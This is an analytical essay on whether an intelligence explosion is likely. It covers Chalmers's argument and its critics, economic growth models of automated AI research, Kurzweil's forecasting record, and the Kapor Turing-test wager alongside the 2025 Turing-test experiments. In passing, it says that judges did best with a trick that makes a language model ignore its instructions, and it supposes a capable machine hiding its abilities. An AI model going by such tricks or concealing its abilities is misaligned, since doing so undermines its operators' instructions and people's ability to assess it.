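"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's dates are far less specific than Kurzweil's. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

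Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to imitate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. In 2010 he thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

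The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods of making intelligence can't be improved to produce more of it. Parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is one of his examples, since programmers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, so this premise is more plausible now than when he wrote.

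Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. If greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, its own best design will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 49 such generations, the machines will be a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, and says himself that an opponent would do best to attack it. If the gains instead halved with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

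Faster machines could make the process much shorter. If each generation is also twice as fast as the last and needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to approach whatever the physical limits are.

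He also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that program better still. Improving that ability must also improve others, and whether skill at programming would lead to skill at science, war or making people happy is a separate question for each. This version is harder to dismiss, but its conclusion is narrower, because a machine could become superhuman at writing software and remain mediocre at much else.

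### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the first premise, or at least Kurzweil's timetable for it. In *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, they described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding a natural system reveals more for scientists to explain. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because a closer look keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

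According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argued that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045, and that the first would require science to speed up enormously.

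Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He repeated his point that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also answered the charge that software does not improve the way hardware does, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

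Neither reply fully answers the objection. A compact genome does not make the brain's design quick to work out. The planning example shows that programmers can greatly reduce the computation a known task takes, but Allen and Greaves were asking when anyone would write software for tasks that no computer could do at all.

Later events have helped Kurzweil's case more than his reply did. The complexity brake applies to the first way of getting the software, understanding the brain, but engineers have since made most of their progress by the third, with deep learning. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but we can no longer infer much from that about when human-level AI will arrive. Their general idea that research gets harder as it advances also applies to the third premise, where it has been a more serious objection.

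### Objections to the third premise

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, collected six objections in his article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. One is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's calculations about scientists who think a million times faster, if anyone takes them to imply deeper thoughts. It does not apply to Chalmers's argument, which treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities and depends on machines gaining intelligence.

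Walsh also objects that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A brilliant chess player may have no idea how to write a chess program. This objection counts against the proportionality thesis, but Chalmers can avoid it by starting from the ability to design AI systems instead of from general intelligence. He also faces Walsh's question of why human intelligence should be the tipping point when nothing else about it is special. The answer is that people are the first animals to build AI systems. If they can build one that is better than they are at building AI systems, they have passed the tipping point, wherever it lies on a wider scale of intelligence.

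His objection from diminishing returns is the case Chalmers had already described, in which each gain is a fraction of the one before. Chalmers considers this the most serious structural obstacle, but answers that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person of his time would have designed nothing important.

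The philosopher David Thorstad, who has made the fullest case against the third premise, finds this answer much too weak. Turing and an average person are close together on the scale, so the difference between them is poor evidence that proportionate returns will continue through dozens of generations, as the argument requires. Thorstad adds that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. I. J. Good and Chalmers offer mainly a plausible mechanism.

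I think Thorstad is right about the evidence in Chalmers's paper.

He also gives positive reasons to expect slower growth: good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains, as in weather forecasting. These effects are real, but whether they outweigh the feedback from better machines depends on how large each effect is, which a list of obstacles doesn't show.

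Walsh also makes a computational version of this argument. For some problems, each small step forward multiplies the computing required. If forecasting the weather one more day ahead took ten times as much computing, a thousandfold improvement in computers would add three days. Self-improving machines would face this limit too. But so do human researchers, who have slower hardware, so the argument doesn't show that people are near the limit of what any mind can do.

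Physical limits raise the same difficulty. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher, argued that a self-improving machine would eventually run into limits on the size and speed of computers, and that self-improvement would only get it there a bit sooner. That is surely true, but the physical limits are remote. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10⁵⁰ operations per second, some 10³⁴ times the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil used for a human brain in 2005. Practical limits on heat, energy and money will apply long before that. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence. His argument counts against the view that physics rules out superintelligence, but it does not show how far beyond people the practical limits lie.

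Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might choose not to build machines more intelligent than themselves, or those machines might choose not to build their successors. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent the development of such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

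### One equation for both outcomes

Economists describe the third premise with a growth equation:

dA/dt = cAᵐ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent m determines how that pace changes as technology improves. As in Moravec's version of this equation, growth is exponential if m is 1 and leads to a mathematical singularity if m is higher. If m is below 1, the pace rises by a smaller percentage than the level of technology does, so the percentage growth rate falls.

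Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the exponent from a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, conservatively estimates that a hundred times as much research effort would speed up progress only about thirtyfold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. They expect a higher λ for AI researchers, because extra copies of a program would be as able as the first. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

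With a fixed number of human researchers, m is 1 − β, which is always below 1, and growth slows. Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently it runs. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. This adds λ to the exponent:

m = 1 + λ − β

Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β. Thorstad observes that ideas become harder to find, which shows that β is greater than zero, but his argument holds only if β is greater than λ.

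The table starts each case with A = 1 and growth of 10 per cent a year.

| Year | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 49 | 30 | 134 | 310 million |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The solutions are (1 + 0.02t)⁵, e^(0.1t) and 1/(1 − 0.02t)⁵, where t is the number of years. The last becomes infinite at year 50, by which time the growth rate in the first has fallen to 5 per cent a year. After ten years, though, the three values are about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and data on technology are rarely accurate enough to tell them apart.

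Progress can still accelerate for a time even if a real limit keeps it from becoming infinite. Suppose technology can improve at most a thousandfold, and progress slows in proportion to the share of that limit already reached. With m = 1.2, A reaches half the limit in year 38 and nine-tenths of it in year 44. An exponential growing at 10 per cent a year would take 62 years to reach half the limit. Ord notes more generally that a model with a singularity can describe much of a real process well, even though something will stop the process before it becomes infinite.

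He also identifies a limit that these equations leave out. Each generation of AI takes time to train and to build the next, and growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential for a while if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. The limit therefore makes a literal singularity less likely, but gives little reason to worry less about the first few generations.

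### How much harder research becomes

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. Companies usually report their research spending rather than the number of researchers, so the economists estimated that number by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers. This kept them from counting higher pay as more research effort.

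"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in almost every case it examines. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, increasing the number of transistors on a chip by about 35 per cent a year, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved roughly every thirteen years since the 1930s.

These results measure progress per year, so they do not settle the matter against Kurzweil. The value of m depends on how many times a technology doubles when research effort doubles. This return equals λ/β, and it is above 1 exactly when m is above 1. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors, a return of about 5. In the same study, the return for the economy as a whole was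 only about a third, measured in doublings of productivity.

Chip research had a high return, but it did not lead to runaway improvement because a chip with twice the transistors could not do the work of twice as many chip designers. AI might be able to do the research that improves AI, so economists have tried to estimate the return on software research.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI systems that can do all the work of AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed amount of hardware. They consider this a serious possibility. Their answer depends on whether the return to software research is above or below 1, and the historical estimates are consistent with either.

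Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data are less reliable than most people realise. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, doubling labour alone raises output by only 26 per cent. They calculate that this dependence on computing power cuts the effective return by about a factor of three, to below 1.

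AI companies improved their software while buying far more hardware, so some apparent gains from research may have come from the hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that this would make existing estimates of software progress too high. Those estimates also measure how much computing it takes to train a model, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing it takes to operate each one. On the other hand, researchers might get around a shortage of computing by learning more from small experiments or choosing methods that need fewer experiments.

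The most detailed estimate to date, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research a given stock of chips can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli separates them because the usual model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, because neither can make up for the other.

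Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability estimate draws on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which finds that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion.

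That is close to even odds, and it may well be too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training. The model is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is important to measure. In the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

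Other economists lean towards slowing. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more in research than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Ideas for improving chips also got harder to find throughout the decades of Moore's law, so the rising cost of progress does not by itself put the return below 1. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) is more sceptical, and according to Smith, Naam saw no acceleration yet in September 2026. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI.

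### When slow tasks hold back fast ones

Suppose a research project consists of ten equally long tasks, all of which must be finished. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of its former time, and further improvement in those nine won't shorten it. This is the simplest form of bottleneck. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

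Severity depends on whether extra work on one task can partly replace work on another. A team with unlimited computer simulations may need fewer laboratory tests, for example, though it still needs some. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, no replacement is possible. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research, and gives the greatest possible output when AI can do a share α of the tasks, relative to human researchers working alone, as:

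(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula with unlimited AI labour.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest speed-up, σ = 0 | Greatest speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Bottlenecks therefore do not rule out very rapid progress, even if AI never learns to do everything. But the result is extremely sensitive to σ, which researchers know only roughly. Estimates of σ also come from research done by people, and nobody knows whether they would hold when one kind of labour is thousands of times more abundant than another.

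Automation could also continue for a long time without accelerating growth. Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines gradually take over the tasks that produce goods and ideas. If they take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady, because the remaining tasks take up an increasing share of the effort. The model fits the past 150 years, when machines took over a lot of work and growth in rich countries barely changed. Explosive growth becomes possible if machines take over every task, or take them over fast enough.

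Kurzweil's account largely leaves out such bottlenecks. He assumes that progress moves as fast as thought, which amounts to assuming that α reaches 1 as soon as machines match people. That is a defensible approximation for software research, where most of the work takes place on computers, but much less so for the drug trials and nanorobots on which the merger of people and machines he predicts depends. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that physical labour would increasingly hold back technology if it did not grow along with intellectual labour.

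### Whether cheaper computing raises output

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book, thought little of its medical claims but took its use of Moore's law seriously. He asked what would happen to the economy if computers improved another thousandfold in twenty years. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he described two possibilities. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink as a share of the economy and further improvements would add almost nothing to growth. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each affected industry would start to improve as fast as computing.

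Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, when the price falls, people buy just enough more to keep their total spending the same. The table shows what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would do at other elasticities.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | Falls to 1/32 |
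| 1 | 1,000 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 4,000 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

An industry that makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 40 per cent a year adds about two percentage points to overall growth. If its share falls to 0.5 per cent, the same growth rate adds only 0.2 points. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because overall growth stays at its familiar 3 per cent or so only if the elasticity is very close to 1. In 2005 he thought it was a bit above 1. In *Singularity draft review* (2005) he remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but said that even a small chance of such rapid growth would be worth planning for.

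Quiggin's argument doesn't contradict Chalmers's premises, since a machine could become superintelligent while computing remained a small part of the economy. It is a stronger objection to Kurzweil, who explains the accelerating growth of computing power partly by growth in spending on it. If the elasticity were 1 or less, cheaper computing would not increase that spending, and the second of his feedback loops would stop.

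The argument's weakness is that elasticity can change. In 2005 nobody could have spent a billion dollars training a language model, however little each calculation cost, because no one knew how. Each new use for computing raises demand for it, and a machine that could do any intellectual work would be the largest new use.

Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November with a new preface. In the November version, he wrote that use of AI is growing fast as AI becomes cheaper, but perhaps not fast enough to repay what companies have spent on data centres. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the investment would be lost. He added that nobody can tell for sure.

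Nordhaus, whose data on the price of computing count against Kurzweil's smooth curve, looked for signs of the second possibility in economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) tests the idea that information technology will cross some boundary after which growth rises rapidly. This could happen in two ways. Consumers could shift their spending towards information goods as these become cheaper, which is Quiggin's mechanism. Or companies could replace workers with computers so easily that capital (machines and software) did more and more of the production and financed its own expansion.

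If companies were replacing workers with machines on the way to a singularity, the signs should appear years in advance. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income. Nordhaus tested for such signs and found that most were absent. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Two tests gave some support, since capital's share of income had risen and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. But both were changing so slowly that a singularity would have been about a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

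Kurzweil accepts part of this evidence. In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he admits that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls this one of the decade's great economic mysteries. He has long argued that official statistics miss much of the value of digital goods, many of which are free. The missing value may explain some of the slowdown, but counting it wouldn't produce the steep acceleration his curves imply.

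The tests are limited by Nordhaus's data, which end before large language models came into wide use. They show that computing alone had not set off an economic singularity by the 2010s, but they provide little evidence about machines that can do research.

Even those might take a long time to appear in the figures. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely within the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5 per cent, an economy doubles in about 16 years, compared with 23 at 3 per cent. That would be a very large change historically, but far slower than the yearly doublings some AI researchers expect. If Moll and Imas are right, AI could become far more capable than people well before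 Nordhaus's tests detected anything, and a government that waited for growth figures to confirm a singularity would be too late to prepare.

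## Kurzweil's forecasting record and the forecasts of others

Planning has to rest on forecasts if growth figures would confirm a singularity too late for anyone to prepare. Kurzweil's forecasts are unusually easy to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, and two of those years have passed.

### The predictions for 2009

Kurzweil has scored his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that looked wrong, and Kurzweil replied that his book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct. By October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (only a few years from coming true), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total,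 a figure that others often repeat, as Luu notes in *Futurist predictions*.

An independent check produced a much lower score. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 14 per cent "weakly false", 32 per cent "false" and 11 per cent undecided.

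| Assessment | Predictions counted | Right | Nearly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 82% | 12% | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 78% | 8% | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 27% | 15% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues still considered 42 per cent impressive for ten-year forecasts, because many were quite specific. But they had no baseline, and it is hard to tell afterwards which predictions were obvious in 1999. They were more bothered by the gap between the volunteers' score and the one Kurzweil gave himself, since it suggested that he does not learn much from feedback. They advised paying more attention to his model of exponential trends than to his personal judgement.

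### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how assessors divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appeared as two statements in Armstrong's list. The first was false and the second trivially true, so a failed forecast counted as half right. One reader instead required every part of a prediction to be right, and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent on a sample of ten for which Armstrong had given him more than 50.

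Vague wording matters even more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he scored this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, examines a similar claim from 2005, that computers would disappear by 2010. That claim is false if read literally, and it predicts almost nothing if read loosely enough for smartphones and tablets to make it true. Rennie argues that on the loose reading it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because his audience could have had such devices in their pockets.

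Rennie also found that Kurzweil sometimes hedged his predictions. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil says only that a new class of drugs would help reduce cancer. In an imagined conversation in the same book, a woman from the future tells him that these drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he was not willing to predict that.

Kurzweil's defence has some merit. He complained that critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored everything he had got right, and several critics did. He also argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years. It would be petty, for example, to count phone software that translates speech as a miss, since it was not on sale in June 2009 but was available for the main smartphones by December.

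Other parts of Kurzweil's defence are weaker. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but his own essay cites analysts who expected chips with the relevant kind of stacking to reach 6 per cent of the market by 2015. His complaint about selective critics does not apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who judged statements in random order and allowed two extra years.

### The predictions for 2019

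Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 24 of them judged the whole list. The volunteers judged more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. About 12 per cent of the judgements were "true" and another 12 per cent "weakly true", for a success rate of about 24 per cent, down from 42 per cent in the earlier exercise.

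The volunteers rated as most accurate, with an average of 1.3, the prediction that the "existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Armstrong pointed out that many people in 1999 expected technology to bring something closer to utopia, so this may have been a less safe guess than it sounds. The next best, at 1.4, was more impressive. Kurzweil predicted that people would use "near-unbreakable encryption technologies", but that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record nearly everything they did.

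All the volunteers agreed on only five statements, and they judged all five false. All five concerned virtual reality. One was that phone calls "routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images" projected into the eyes. Another was that "the all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing", meaning a virtual world that people can feel as well as see. Splitting the text into statements counted against Kurzweil here, because one large mistake about virtual reality was counted as at least five false statements.

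His score fell, as one would expect of any forecaster looking twice as far ahead. The lower score can't be used directly as a probability for 2029, because his AI forecast is not a random item from the list. He did worst on new hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, and on virtual reality, and better on software. In 1999 he predicted that neural networks would be in wide use twenty years later, which few people would have guessed at the time.

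### Whether a late success counts

Some of Kurzweil's predictions that were false in 2019 have since come true. He had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance. This became true in 2020, but only because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and offices and schools later reopened, so it would be generous to credit him for it. He deserves more credit for predicting automatic captions and translation of ordinary conversation, because they became useful through the advances in software he was counting on.

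A prediction that comes true after its deadline is evidence that Kurzweil understood where a technology was heading, but it should not count as a correct forecast. Most of his predictions describe inventions that stay in use once they exist, so his score will almost certainly rise if the deadline is extended. He has also said that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong, and that he began studying trends to get the timing right.

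Recording how late each prediction was would be more informative than a second pass mark. If Kurzweil's predictions usually come true about ten years late, human-level AI would arrive around 2039 instead of 2029. If developments usually take twice as long as he predicts, the thirty years he allowed in 1999 become sixty, and the date moves to 2059. Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039, which could help distinguish these patterns. The delay may also differ by field, and AI software could arrive on time while medicine and virtual reality run decades late.

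### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's most important forecast for 2029 is that a machine will pass the Turing test, and a bet sets unusually precise terms for judging it. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that this would happen by the end of 2029. Kapor doubted that a machine without a body and a human life could imitate a person under close questioning. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Brand's Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

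Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

1. A committee consists of Kurzweil, Kapor (or people they nominate) and a third member with a middle position. It chooses three judges, and three people to compete with the computer.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial.
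3. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or a machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The computer has to meet both conditions, and even a perfect imitation would have only a 9/16 chance, or 56 per cent, of meeting the second, the ranking test, in a single trial. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked the candidates at random, the computer's median rank would be 3 or 4 half the time, and it would then always meet the condition. It would also meet it in some of the cases where its median was 2, which adds another 1/16. However, Kurzweil's side can ask for sessions before 2029, and each session includes at least three trials.

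The wager is still open. In 2014 contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory, but he tested the program himself and published the unimpressive transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expects human-level AI around 2029.

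### The Turing-test experiments of 2025 and 2026

The best evidence so far comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The judges, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, also took turns as the person being judged.

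Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 185 of 254 games, or 73 per cent, when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, won 56 per cent of its games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent and Llama 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, which shows that the judges could usually, but not always, recognise a weak program.

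The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an added replication with fifteen-minute conversations. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether the result depended on English by having judges try to tell a language model from a person in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish to be harder for the model. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is close to guessing, but with so few games, judges who could identify the person nearly two-thirds of the time might easily have produced the same result.

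These experiments do not settle the wager, whose terms are much more demanding.

| | Kapor wager | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Length of interview | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once, or fifteen in the replication |
| Competitors | Three people | One person |
| Standard for passing | Fool two judges and rank level with two people | Win about half the games or more |

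Two hours gives a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The choice of judges may matter even more. In 61 per cent of games the judges made small talk about daily life, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or used a known trick for making a language model ignore its instructions, but few did. Marcus therefore objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling ordinary people does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that the result shows only that engineers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test.

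Still, the experiments make it more likely that Kurzweil will win. Turing forecast in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool 30 per cent of judges after five minutes, and GPT-4.5 did far better. The models in the main study are also well behind those of late 2026. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 85 per cent chance, as of September 2025, that a machine would pass under the wager's rules. That estimate seems reasonable, though nobody has reported a two-hour test with expert judges, which would be much better evidence.

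The bet can show whether Kurzweil was right about the Turing test, but not whether human-level AI has arrived by 2029. In 2002, both men assumed that a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass, but GPT-4.5 often won by seeming ordinary and making mistakes. Bergen told his university's news service that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed and still deny that they are intelligent. A machine that did every job better than people could also fail the test if it didn't hide its abilities.

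### Whether experts pick dates within their own lifetimes

Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Critics have long suspected that people predict transformative technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected predictions by colleagues at MIT about when people would upload their minds, and the dates tended to fall around each predictor's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later named this the Maes-Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau.

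Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on a much larger collection. Of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong assigned each of these a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of those, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law did not hold.

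This test rules out a strict version of the claim, in which people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. A looser version could still be true, because someone who hopes that AI will save them should be happy with any date before their death. Kurzweil derived 2029 from trends in computing and brain research, and the weaknesses of that derivation are better reasons to doubt the date than his age is.

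Of the 95 predictions, 62 came from experts and 33 from non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Experts disagreed with each other as widely as non-experts did, with a standard deviation of about 26 years in each group, excluding dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI gave people no visible advantage in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

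They thought this was to be expected, because experts judge best when they face similar cases again and again and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. Steady work is also easier to predict than a new idea, and their example of an idea that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. (The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.)

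Unlike most of these forecasters, Kurzweil has kept to the same date. A person who always says "in twenty years" never has to face a failed prediction, but Kurzweil said thirty years in 1999, and that date is now only three years away.

### How far 2029 stood from expert opinion

When *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, Kurzweil's date was far outside mainstream opinion. Nobody ran a large survey of AI researchers at the time, and the closest substitute is a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said that they never would.

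| Year of survey | People asked | Median date | Years after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 123 people at the conference | After 2056 | More than 27 |
| 2012 to 2013 | Four groups of experts | 2040 to 2050 | 11 to 21 |
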